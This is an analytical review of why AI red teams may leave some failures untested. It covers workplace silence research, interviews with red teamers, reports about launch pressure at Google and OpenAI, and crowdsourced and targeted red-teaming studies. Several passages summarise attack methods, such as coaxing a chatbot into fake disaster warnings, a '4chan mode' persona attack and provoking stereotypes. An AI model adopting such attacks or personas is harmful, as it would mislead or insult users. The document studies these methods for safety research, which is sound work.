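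People who hold such beliefs may not feel frightened. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". This is close to a taboo, and it suggests that an evaluator could honestly say in a survey that she isn't afraid of anyone and still keep a good deal to herself.

However, the five beliefs are about manner, audience, evidence and consequences rather than particular subjects, so on their own they would make an employee cautious about everything. They could create a taboo on one subject if a powerful person at the company is responsible for it. If a vice-president designed the chatbot's warm personality, an evaluator who believes that criticism offends creators has a reason to keep quiet about flattery but not about weapons.

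The belief that people need solid data before they speak up could affect red teamers differently. An evaluator who has seen two fawning answers has only a hunch until somebody tests it. If she waits for proof before mentioning it, she may never get the time to look for any.

A taboo would affect a whole team only if the team's members shared such beliefs. In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate…*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues (2021) surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 Portuguese organisations, including hotels, banks and healthcare providers. They used a shortened questionnaire with two statements for each of the five beliefs. About 23 per cent of the variation in the beliefs lay between teams, so colleagues resembled each other more than chance would predict. But most of the variation was between members of the same team,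 so a typical team contained people who disagreed about when to keep quiet.

The survey also asked employees whether they had recently stayed silent about a problem out of fear, or because they thought nothing would change. Knoll and colleagues first tried to predict the answers from how open people thought their manager and organisation were. These perceptions accounted for roughly 12 per cent of the variation in fearful silence and 25 per cent of the variation in resigned silence. Adding the implicit beliefs raised the figures to 27 and 34 per cent, so the beliefs matter, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

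Teams with more open managers held the beliefs less strongly. Knoll and colleagues found no clear relationship between the beliefs and the climate of the whole organisation once they accounted for the manager. Edmondson likewise told Harvard Magazine that openness was "very much a local phenomenon", with large differences between units of the same hospital. If AI companies are similar, a chief executive's public commitment to candour is weak evidence of what a given red team will tell its manager.

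Knoll and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they cannot show that managers shaped the beliefs. Cautious people may have joined the same teams, or outspoken ones may have left.

### Being afraid and expecting to be ignored

Over several months, an evaluator can both raise more concerns and withhold more than a colleague does, so whatever increases voice does not necessarily reduce silence. One evaluator might raise twenty concerns and hold back ten, while a colleague who notices very little raises two and holds back none. Voice and silence are opposites only for a single concern, which an evaluator either raises or doesn't.

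In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a meta-analysis of 162 papers, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) found a correlation of only −.15 between voice and silence, so how much someone speaks up reveals almost nothing about how much they withhold. Researchers had studied silence much less than voice, so the data covered about 12,500 respondents for silence and more than 50,000 for voice.

Sherf and colleagues argue that people speak up to achieve something and stay silent to avoid harm to themselves. They therefore predicted that voice would depend mainly on perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something, and that silence would depend mainly on psychological safety. The meta-analysis supported both predictions. Of the variation in voice that the researchers could predict, perceived impact accounted for 67 per cent and psychological safety for 28. For silence, psychological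 safety accounted for 85 per cent and perceived impact for 11. These are shares of the predictable variation only, so psychological safety explains less than 85 per cent of the total variation in silence.

The researchers then followed a group of employees for six months and found the same pattern. Perceived impact and psychological safety predicted later voice and silence, but voice and silence did not predict later changes in perceived impact or psychological safety. This makes it less likely that people first fall silent and then invent a reason.

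An AI company might therefore have two evaluators who contribute equally little, for different reasons. One might have filed six reports about flattery, only for someone to close each without comment. Nobody was unpleasant to her, and she would happily file a seventh if she thought anyone would read it. The other might have seen a colleague lose a promotion after criticising a launch, so he keeps his own doubts to himself.

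Protecting the frightened evaluator from retaliation, or letting him report anonymously, might get him to speak. Neither would do much for the evaluator who has already filed six reports, because an anonymous report is just as easy to ignore. She needs to see what happened to her reports and, if managers decided not to act, why. But showing that reports reach senior people might make him more nervous, since they may be the people he fears.

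It is easy to find hospital staff who feel that reporting problems is futile. In *Learning from patient safety incidents*, a study of a new method for discussing incidents, nurses in a recovery unit described the old reporting system as a closed loop between the person who reported and management. They were frustrated that they heard so little after making a report.

The two motives often occur together. Among the Portuguese employees, silence out of fear and silence out of resignation had a correlation of .66 within teams. Resignation, like fear, can make a person actively withhold a concern, rather than just speak up less. A company that isn't sure which motive is keeping people silent would benefit from providing both protection and feedback.

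### From speaking to searching

All of this research is about what people do with something they already know or suspect, but the second premise is about tests that evaluators never run.

The questionnaires also don't measure how hard people look for problems. Lee and Dahinten (2021), in *Psychological Safety as a Mediator of the Relationship Between Inclusive Leadership*, surveyed 526 South Korean nurses and measured speaking up, withholding and error reporting separately. They found that psychological safety helped explain why nurses with inclusive managers did better on all three. But a nurse could report every error she sees without looking very hard for errors.

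Some evidence concerns behaviour closer to searching. Edmondson described a team at the furniture company that stained wood and showed parts to outsiders for a second opinion without telling them what the concern was. This is a good way to look for unknown faults, because the outsider might notice a different one. The team had also gone from resenting people who pointed out drips to thanking them. But this was one team, and drips on furniture are not a taboo subject.

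Of the outcomes in the meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues, creativity is perhaps the closest to imagining a failure. Its correlation with psychological safety was .13 for individuals and .29 for groups, well below the correlations for learning behaviour. One might expect a stronger link if fear severely limited what people could think of. But a person can be very creative about products and still never think of a question that would embarrass their boss.

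The best reason to think that reluctance to speak up also affects the search for problems is that many tests require permission. An evaluator who needs a week of computing time to check for flattery has to ask for it, which is a form of speaking up. Fear, or a sense that asking is futile, could therefore prevent the test as well as the report. This argument doesn't assume that taboos limit what evaluators can imagine. It applies best to tests that need a lot of resources or fall outside the agreed plan, and much less to an awkward question that an evaluator can type into a chatbot on her own initiative.

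Even she might not bother if she expects managers to ignore the result. With a long list of possible tests and only a few days, it makes sense to choose the ones that might change something. Over time, if a company never acts on findings about a subject, its evaluators could end up never testing it, even though none of them finds the subject improper.

Knowing about a problem and keeping quiet can also be unpleasant. In the meta-analysis by Sherf and colleagues, silence was much more strongly related to burnout than voice was. Lainidi and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, reached a similar overall conclusion from 84 studies of nearly 35,000 people. Those who withheld more and spoke up less tended to be more burnt out. An evaluator who suspects that a test would reveal something she'd have to keep quiet about may have a motive not to run it,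 but this is speculation, since neither group of researchers asked whether people avoid learning things they would have to withhold.

Knoll and colleagues propose that avoidance can also develop in a group. Team members first discuss openly whether to challenge the boss, decide against it, and eventually stop discussing the question. After a while they may not remember having decided anything. The researchers suggest that such shared beliefs also influence what a team pays attention to. If they are right, silence could gradually become a blind spot. They did not test the idea, and they had no data on how teams change over time.

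Red teamers may be less inhibited than nurses about reporting problems. A nurse who reports a drug error may be confessing her own mistake or accusing a colleague of hurting a patient, whereas a red teamer who makes a chatbot misbehave has done her job well, and the fault is in a model that perhaps hundreds of people helped build.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have closed the gap. Recent healthcare research, including *Transformational Leadership and the Reporting of Patient Safety Events Among Emergency Nurses*, still focuses largely on reporting. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety and Patient Safety*, a recent review of nursing teams, links low psychological safety to silence, underreporting and concealment of errors, all of which begin after somebody has noticed a problem.

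AI companies could run a better test than hospitals can. Edmondson thought that separating actual errors from detected ones was "not feasible in most naturalistic organizational settings", because nobody has a complete list of the errors staff make. A company can train a model to misbehave in known ways and then see which of those failures its red team finds.

Researchers would first ask evaluators privately how risky and how useful it would be to raise each of about thirty subjects. They would then plant ten failures in subjects the evaluators had called risky and ten in subjects they had called safe, after checking with outside testers that both sets were equally hard to find.

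If the red team's logs show tests for eight failures in each set but its reports mention only three of the risky ones, its members are withholding findings, and the second premise is wrong about them. If the logs show tests for eight of the safe failures but only three of the risky ones, the team is avoiding the risky subjects, and its answers about usefulness would help show whether the reason is fear or a sense of futility. The team members would have to believe they were doing ordinary work, because people who know they are being watched for avoidance will probably test everything.

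## What red teamers say about limits on their work

Until a company runs an experiment like that, the most direct evidence comes from asking red teamers about their jobs, which few researchers have managed to do. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, observe that outsiders have little opportunity to study commercial red teams and that companies have little incentive to disclose what their teams do. As a result, it is unclear which harms get too little attention.

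Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or do closely related work. They recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked interviewees to suggest others. Ten worked for technology companies, five were university researchers, and two worked on government projects. The interviewees' average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Two were responsible for testing for racial and religious bias, so their official duties included some sensitive subjects.

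The researchers asked about daily routines, testing strategies, harmful content and relations with colleagues. None of their published sample questions is about tests that people considered and dropped, which is the evidence the second premise most needs. But interviewees said a lot about why their work found less than it could have.

Ren and colleagues group these reasons under three headings. "Resistance" means an organisation refuses to make the changes its red team's findings call for. "Mediocracy" means it does just enough to keep regulators away. "Inertia" means a red team finds little because of how the team works, even though the system is unsafe.

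### When an attack succeeds too well

Many organisations pair the red team with a "blue team", which defends the system under attack. One interviewee, a contractor who tested AI systems for other companies, said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss "subtly hinted that we needed to let the blue team win" to avoid trouble later. The boss had also implied at the start that the red team shouldn't be too harsh. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

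The hint came at the testing stage, but Ren and colleagues don't report how the team responded. The testers might have tried gentler attacks, or they might have run the planned attacks and described the results mildly. In the second case, the loss came at the recording or reporting stage.

A second contractor tested weather-forecasting software. His team got the AI to invent weather disasters and added some entertaining touches, and the project's leaders liked the result enough to consider using it in social media promotion. The testers also found a way into the system behind the software and paused the sensors linked to the AI. The defenders, known as the blue team, could not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's basic design. Eventually the leaders became furious and ordered the testers to stop their attacks. "They want the blue team to win," the contractor told the interviewers.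 Various leaders also told the team that its approach was "unsustainable".

These leaders were happy to see some fake disaster warnings, even though the subject is alarming. They objected when the attacks exposed a failure that would be very expensive to repair. Somebody had completed the first four stages by imagining the failure, testing for it, recording it and telling people with authority. The process broke down at the fifth stage, when those people had to act. Their order then stopped further tests.

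Both contractors were willing to test, but their managers held them back. The second premise is about evaluators who hold themselves back, so these cases support it only if testers learn from them to leave basic design alone on the next project. That is quite plausible, but Ren and colleagues did not follow anyone across projects.

The pressure resembles a taboo because leaders conveyed the rule through hints and anger, and because it concerned a particular subject, the system's architecture. Ren and colleagues argue that the timing of red teaming makes such rules likely. Eleven interviewees said red teaming usually started after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes started just before release. By then, acting on a finding about basic design means redoing months of work.

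However, a manager with a week left before launch has an ordinary reason to prefer problems that engineers can fix in that time. If the same manager would react just as angrily to the same finding a year before launch, the deadline is a poor explanation and a taboo is more likely.

The two contractors' stories may not be independent either. Both men worked for outsourcing firms and discussed AI weather warnings. The second man's red team had six members, as did the first man's team on the government project. Some interviewees had recruited others, so the two could have been describing the same project. If so, the study's most striking evidence of pressure from above comes from one workplace.

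Other conflicts were open. One of the two women in the study tested an app that lets customers try on clothes and make-up virtually. Early versions did not meet Apple's App Store standards, which put everyone under pressure, and colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. People who can joke about a disagreement can presumably discuss it, and it probably helped that Apple set the standard.

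### Sexual material and who presents it

The other woman, who worked for an e-commerce company, described something closer to a taboo in the everyday sense. She said people felt slightly uncomfortable when a male colleague showed the red team AI-generated pornographic images, but the atmosphere was "much more normal" when a woman presented the same material.

A woman who joined a team that checked for AI-generated pornography said it was mostly male when she started. Some men who disliked the work left or moved to other tasks, and managers shifted it to women, whom they regarded as more "stable" and less likely to quit. By the time of the interview, she said, women did all of it. Ren and colleagues add that male red teamers' concerns about the arrangement were often dismissed. One interviewee, a university researcher, attributed the discomfort to cultural differences, saying that generative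 AI comes from Western countries where women are supposedly more comfortable with sexual content.

The discomfort arose when somebody had to show colleagues the results. For men, at least, this amounted to a taboo on raising the subject. The company kept testing for pornography, but the taboo shifted the burden of that work onto the women.

It could still affect coverage. A man testing for something else might come across a failure involving sexual content and decide not to present it. A company with no women on its red team might stop pursuing the subject. Ren and colleagues report neither, and their evidence about presentations comes mainly from one person at one company.

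### Lists of sensitive terms

To check whether a chatbot avoids the subjects a government wants it to avoid, testers have to ask about them. One interviewee, an academic expert on risk and crisis management, helped red-team a chatbot the government developed. His team received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. The testers wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce any of the terms.

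Another interviewee worked for a large social media platform, on an AI system that writes comments under users' posts. He and three colleagues also had a list of keywords to watch for, and each was responsible for a different part.

The terms on such lists are presumably among the riskiest to say in public, yet testers spend their days trying to make chatbots say them, which is the opposite of what the second premise predicts. A tester who is asked why they repeatedly typed a forbidden term can point to the list. Even an extremely sensitive subject, it seems, can get thorough testing if someone in authority has put it on the plan.

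Testers who work from a list may also test little else. The man at the social media platform said that his team's discussions were "limited to the assigned keywords" and had no broader goal. A team that wrote three prompts for each of 5,000 terms would run 15,000 tests without learning whether the chatbot flatters people or gives dangerous medical advice in polite language. It may not even catch every forbidden idea, because a chatbot could express one through a pun or nickname that isn't on the list.

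Most of these losses occur at the first two stages. A team can overlook medical advice because its members believe their job is to check the list, even if none of them finds the topic embarrassing.

Testers might also be reluctant to test the list of sensitive terms. A chatbot also fails when it refuses an innocent question because it contains a listed term, but a tester who reports this is in effect complaining that the censors are too strict. None of the interviewees quoted by Ren and colleagues describes checking for such refusals. The list may be another correction that nobody checks, or the subject may not have come up in the interviews.

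Ren and colleagues treat the lists as an example of mediocracy, since companies test for what a regulator will punish and neglect the rest. The e-commerce tester said her company would not be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". She thought regulators were unlikely to single it out, and that being the safest would mean a worse experience for customers. This is a commercial decision about how safe to be. She discussed it readily, at least with an interviewer who had promised her anonymity, so a taboo adds little to the explanation.

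### Habits that narrow the search

Red teamers can also miss things because they know their colleagues' work too well. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that internal red teamers know how the developers trained a model and tend to look for bugs that the training method suggests, which leads them into the developers' "defense trap" and makes them less creative.

The expert on risk management faced a different restriction. His manager told the red team to use its imagination and skip attacks already described online, because the engineers would have fixed those. The testers could easily have thought of the old attacks, so any failures they missed this way were missed because they didn't test for them. The manager may have been wrong about the fixes, and the easiest way to find out would have been to try the attacks again.

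Many people who design tests start from somebody else's definition of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues investigated this by interviewing 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are better evidence of how researchers build tests than of how employees treat each other. But companies can use public collections too, so a gap in a popular collection could become a gap in many companies' tests.

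Twelve interviewees had built their own collections and ten had reused existing ones. Those who reused a collection generally accepted its categories. One interviewee used BeaverTails, a public collection that sorts malicious questions into 14 categories of harm. The collection listed more than 100 harmful actions, but he found that most of the sentences were rewordings of the same few. Another used an automatic classifier to find offensive answers and so adopted its definition of offensiveness. Some had chosen a collection because little else was available, or because they wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers that had used it.

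None of this requires a taboo among the people who reuse the collections.

A few people excluded topics or prompts on purpose. One interviewee concentrated on requests for illegal advice because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench collection because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. Both gave reasons that a colleague could dispute.

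A third case is harder to classify. A research scientist in Israel was building a set of prompts to test how models treat stigmatised people. His team collected candidate stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. The team had therefore considered some stigmas and chosen not to test them. They may have limited the scope to examples that American users would recognise, or they may have been uncomfortable with some of the stigmas, and "reasonable" could cover either reason.

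Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners tend to overlook who uses a model, in what setting, and in what kind of conversation. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees tested models with a single prompt and a single answer. Those tests might miss a chatbot that praises a bad business plan more warmly each time the user expresses doubt. The interviewees also rarely considered whether particular groups, such as teenagers or older adults, might be at greater risk.

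These omissions have a fairly mundane explanation. Twenty of the 22 interviewees saw red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts for any that would break the model. Someone with that goal wants a high success rate and varied prompts, and cares little about who would be hurt by the answers. All 22 had trained in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with an expert from another field.

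OpenAI flagged one lab's red-teaming study as a violation of its terms of use and cut off the lab's access. The study necessarily involved harmful content.

### Company rules about sensitive research

Companies have also had written rules about sensitive subjects. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) describes a Google policy that added a round of review for papers on certain subjects. These subjects included China, Iran, Israel, religion, the oil industry, COVID-19, insurance, self-driving vehicles, content recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services.

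Google asked researchers in at least three cases to refrain from portraying its technology negatively, according to internal messages and interviews reported by Dave and Dastin of Reuters. A senior manager reviewing a study of recommendation systems told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. Google's reasoning, according to an internal web page the reporters quote, was that seemingly inoffensive projects were increasingly raising ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Google declined to comment on the report.

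The policy was written down, so it was not itself a taboo, and it mostly concerned publication. The research for the recommendation study was already done when the manager asked for a positive tone. Google's engineers could still have fixed the problems in that study, whatever the tone of the published version.

But Google also asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing topics such as facial analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. That gives a researcher choosing between two equally interesting projects a reason to pick the one that doesn't require meetings with three other departments. Over several years, a company could end up knowing less about the subjects it considers sensitive without ever banning research on them. Reuters doesn't report that anyone dropped a project for this reason, and the policy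 was for research scientists, whose work only partly overlaps with red teaming.

Google's list and the Chinese keyword lists both named sensitive subjects, but they created opposite incentives for employees. A Chinese tester had to investigate the listed terms to do his job, while a Google researcher could save time by avoiding the listed topics. Whether such a list widens or narrows testing seems to depend on what the company tells employees to do with it.

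In a later complaint about publishing at OpenAI, former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. If he was right, the public learned less about these risks than it should have, but his account doesn't show that anyone inside OpenAI stopped looking for them.

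### Warnings before a launch

According to Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, experts reviewed Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, before its 2023 release to see whether it complied with the company's published AI principles. They reportedly concluded that it was unsafe and that Google should not launch it. An anonymous former employee alleged that Jen Gennai, then the director of Google's Responsible Innovation team, edited the experts' responses and passed the product up to the company's leaders despite the warnings.

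Gennai defended the decision, saying that Bard was a preview product and that a demo would not typically go through those review steps. A Google spokesperson told Fox that the claims were old, reflected "a single former employee's view" and misrepresented how the company launches its AI products.

If the former employee is right, the reviewers thought of the failures, looked for them and documented them, and their warning was then weakened before it reached the people who could act on it. That would be a serious problem, but it is nearly the opposite of a team being too inhibited to look for failures.

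The same source said that some employees wanted to examine Bard's training data because early results were "concerning", and that one suggested building a tool to find out what the model had learned from it. By the source's account, managers refused because Google was losing to ChatGPT and had to get its product to market. The source also claimed that product teams could refuse requests for fairness testing because they and the fairness specialists reported to different leaders.

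These failures would have been missed at the testing stage, as the claim about taboos predicts. But the employees had proposed the tests openly, and the managers objected to the delay. According to the source, managers had stopped caring about fairness and bias and were worried mainly about child sexual abuse material and harm to politicians that could damage Google's image. People can neglect a subject because they find it unimportant, even if they don't find it improper.

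All of this comes from one unnamed person, whose account Google disputes. But the source's complaints about procedure are specific enough that someone with access to Google's records could check them. For example, the source said that Google assigned reviews through an online form with no alerts, and that some reviewers had no background in AI.

David Robinson, who more recently criticized OpenAI under his own name, left the company in October 2026 after three and a half years, during which he led transparency work on its safety team. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches. He explained his departure in an essay for The Atlantic, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the phrase that attracted the most attention.

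Robinson's complaint was about speed, though a broken culture could also include taboos. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but thought the company took too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". In his view, OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its protections, which guarantees that something will occasionally go wrong. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning prevent a single mistake from causing a disaster.

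OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin notes that the company shelved the launch of a model in its Astra series that same week because the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests.

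Robinson's account is compatible with many missed failures, since haste can cause losses at all five stages. But it supports lack of time as the explanation and gives no example of a subject that OpenAI's evaluators felt unable to test. Robinson was responsible for the published reports, so he was well placed to notice if findings on some subject regularly went missing between the tests and the report. He may have been less likely to notice if nobody proposed tests on a subject.

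### How much the interviews can support

The first premise is only that raising some subjects at work can have bad consequences for the person who does it, so a few believable examples are enough to support it. The Chinese interviews include at least two such subjects: flaws in a system's basic design and, for men, pornographic images. It is harder to tell from interviews how common these consequences are. People who agree to an interview may have more grievances than their colleagues, which would make the problem look more common than it is, or they may work at companies relaxed enough that they feel able to talk, which would make it look less common.

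Company employees are especially hard to recruit for interviews. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry, and three (19 per cent) agreed to take part. Of the other 60 people they invited, 19 (32 per cent) agreed. Non-disclosure agreements may explain some of the difference. If so, those who did not take part probably include many of the people who know most about what companies prefer not to discuss.

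The second premise gets much less support. In most of these accounts, someone had run a test or wanted to, then faced a manager's order, a deadline or a superior who edited the result. Nobody Ren and colleagues quote describes dropping an idea for a test because the subject felt improper.

With so few interviewees, that absence doesn't prove much. If one red teamer in ten had dropped a test for this reason and would admit it to an interviewer, a random sample of 17 would include no such person about 17 per cent of the time, because 0.9^17 is roughly 0.17. This sample also wasn't random, five of the 17 were university researchers rather than internal evaluators, and the interviewers were mainly interested in other things.

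It is also uncertain how well the Chinese findings apply elsewhere. Testers at an American company don't normally work from a government list of forbidden terms, so they may have less official justification for asking about politically sensitive subjects. In that respect, taboos could influence testing more in California than in Beijing. Pressure not to delay a launch, however, seems much the same in both places.

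## How the make-up of a red team changes what it finds

If a subject is awkward to discuss in California but routine in Beijing, a company could try to cover it by choosing different testers. Critics of internal red teams often recommend this, and researchers have tried several versions, including paying a crowd of strangers and recruiting the people a chatbot's answer would insult.

### A crowd that chose its own subjects

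Anthropic's early exercise with crowdworkers is dated, since the chatbots were far weaker than today's, but it shows what people test when nobody assigns them a subject. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by 324 people recruited in the United States, 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, ten were Black, one was Hispanic and two were 65 or older. The researchers collected the data anonymously, so they could not check whether people's backgrounds affected what they tested.

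The instructions did not define harm. They listed a few example topics and otherwise told the workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per conversation. They also warned workers that they might see upsetting material and encouraged them to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk. No topic was compulsory, so workers could avoid any they found distressing.

This policy was humane, and most of the workers seem to have enjoyed the job, but it made nobody responsible for the unpleasant subjects. When reviewers labelled a random sample of 1,000 conversations, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent misconduct such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common. The labels don't show why. People may have avoided these subjects because they were distressing, or hate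 speech may simply be what comes to mind when someone asks for "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", as the instructions did.

A private aversion to a distressing subject isn't a taboo, but the subject will still go untested if most of a crowd shares the aversion and everyone is free to act on it. A large crowd gives less protection against this than its size suggests. In one crowdsourced red team, about 50 workers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks. The team's Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some saved time by using a template to ask for an insulting term for one group after another.

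None of the crowdworkers tried to get the chatbot to write malicious code, although the models were trained on a good deal of code. Embarrassment probably wasn't the reason. The researchers could have mentioned code in the instructions but preferred not to steer people.

A few of Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a type of attack that several hundred outside testers had missed. They asked the chatbot to play a malevolent character, for example by entering "4chan mode", named after a web forum known for offensive posts, and it did. Nobody compared the hours each group spent, and the staff knew the models well, but the case shows that testers who are free of an employer's unwritten rules don't necessarily search more widely.

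### Assigning the awkward subjects

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach in January 2024 and assigned most of what its testers did. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. Before each conversation, a program filled in a template:

1. It picked a rule from the company's content policy, such as the ban on promoting hatred, for the tester to make the chatbot break.
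2. It set how hard the tester should push: a little, moderately or as hard as possible.
3. It picked a use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment.
4. It asked the tester to choose a topic and commit to it before starting.
5. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, it picked a group for the chatbot to insult. The list had four racial groups, three genders and eight combinations, such as Hispanic women.

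One tester might therefore have to coax out hatred of Asian men while pretending to want a funny story, and then stereotypes about women while pretending to do research. The program chose groups at random, so nobody could quietly skip one as too awkward. White people and men were on the list too, so testers looked for bias in directions they might not have considered. In one case, a reviewer had to decide whether the chatbot had stereotyped white women by reminding a user that not all of them are racist. A team using this method would be much less likely to correct a bias against one group without checking for the reverse.

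The instructions also gave testers explicit permission for work that might involve "behaving in ways that would otherwise be considered unethical" and included a promise that nobody would ever attribute a tester's words to them. These measures address both the moral and practical penalties that can sustain a taboo, at least for testers who believe the promise.

To see whether the template changed what people tested, the researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from their own exercise, from Anthropic's and from a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, and sorted them by similarity into 20 clusters. The cluster about gender or racial bias contained 1,013 DeepMind conversations and 140 from Anthropic. For medical topics the figures were 564 and 139. But one cluster of requests for help with malicious acts had 39 DeepMind conversations and 797 from Anthropic. The template shifted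 testing toward the subjects on DeepMind's list, but there is little sign that it widened the range of subjects overall.

A fourth sample consisted of conversations that real users had flagged because they disliked what the chatbot did. About 30 per cent of these (954 out of 3,165) fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with less than 2 per cent in each of the three red-teaming samples. Some of the difference may come from the models and from what each group could do with them. Still, a chatbot giving advice might flatter someone's bad plan, and three very different sets of testers, few of whom can have had a stake in a product launch, almost entirely ignored this area. They were trying to get the chatbot to do something forbidden, which bad advice in a pleasant tone doesn't appear to be.

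### Who judges the answers

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether it matters who rates a conversation. For hate speech and stereotypes, most raters belonged to the group that the tester had tried to get the chatbot to insult, but the researchers gave some conversations to people outside that group. Group members thought the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the hate speech rule in 50 per cent of cases, and non-members in 41 per cent. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

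The size of the overall gap is unclear because the paper's text gives 45 per cent for members and 30 for non-members, while its results table gives 45 and 39. The separate figures for the two rules are closer to those in the table, so the smaller gap is more believable.

Members more often objected to indirect references or supposedly flattering stereotypes. Non-members were more likely to mention a disclaimer or refusal when they excused the chatbot. But neither group was simply stricter, since non-members seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

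When two raters disagreed strongly, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate verdict, and the researchers kept all three verdicts. A majority vote would often have discarded the minority's view.

Matching made less difference to the attacks. Testers who belonged to the targeted group got the chatbot to break the assigned rule 26 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for other testers, and the difference was not significant. Belonging to the group seems to have helped people recognise an insult more than provoke one. A company that hires a varied group to write prompts but a uniform group to grade the answers could lose most of the benefit.

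This experiment doesn't show whether varied testers would think of different subjects, because the program supplied the subject. *Going PLACES* (2026) addresses that question more directly. Researchers asked people in the Global South to test image generators in their own linguistic setting. The kinds of harm and the groups that people targeted varied with the language of the prompt, and religion came up more often in Arabic, Hausa and Kannada than in other languages. An English-speaking team could also have written prompts about religion, but it might have written fewer or had other religious conflicts in mind.

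### What experience adds, and what it costs

In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for a university outside the Seoul area. Graduates of these universities face prejudice from employers and potential spouses, and many people consider this fair because they think exam results reflect effort. A list of harms written in California would probably omit this prejudice.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of such universities to spend 45 minutes trying to provoke a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, into repeating the prejudice. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful.

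One participant worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. He asked ChatGPT to imagine such a parent interviewing a tutor and then gossiping about the tutor to a friend. The chatbot described the tutor as shabby and lacking confidence, details the participant had not supplied. Among the subtler failures, participants most often marked answers that assumed regional universities were inferior (35 times). They also objected when a chatbot treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised its victims to overcome it by themselves.

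That advice may be less encouraging to outsiders than it sounds, because the study had no comparison group and can't show how graduates of Seoul universities would have done with the same hints and the same 45 minutes. Given the DeepMind result, they might have provoked just as many insults but recognised fewer of them.

Educational prejudice is a sensitive topic in South Korea, and participants said they had rarely found a safe place to talk about it. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more time. As with the Chinese testers and their lists of forbidden terms, an official assignment seems to have made a difficult subject easier to pursue. But the participants had volunteered for a study of that subject, and nobody knows how many would have proposed it to an employer.

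The work was also painful for participants, whose distress and negative emotions rose sharply during the session. They became more conscious of stigma and felt worse about their group's standing, although their individual self-esteem did not clearly change. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five people, even though they had already turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. One man whose attacks all failed described his shame at trying to make the chatbot say that he was "somehow inferior". The study had no control group, so it is hard to say how much of the distress came from reading insults about oneself rather than insults of any kind.

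The people best placed to recognise a failure may therefore have the most reason to avoid looking for it. In a company, they would also have to show the results to colleagues. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which ethics work at AI companies often fell to staff from marginalised groups, who volunteered for it and seldom advanced their careers by doing it. An evaluator who notices this pattern might prefer to test for something else, such as hacking.

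### Background, outlook and independence

People who call for more diverse red teams tend to conflate three properties: variety in the testers' demographic backgrounds, variety in their political or moral outlooks, and independence from the company that built the model. A team can easily have one without the others. For example, ten testers from five ethnic groups may all share the same politics and work for the company that built the model.

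*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, a paper by the organisers of a set of public red-teaming exercises in late 2024, argues that in-house teams are too uniform and not properly "blinded", presumably because employees know too much about what the developer expects. It also argues that standard lists of harms are too general for the places where people will use a product. The organisers' first exercise, run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled.

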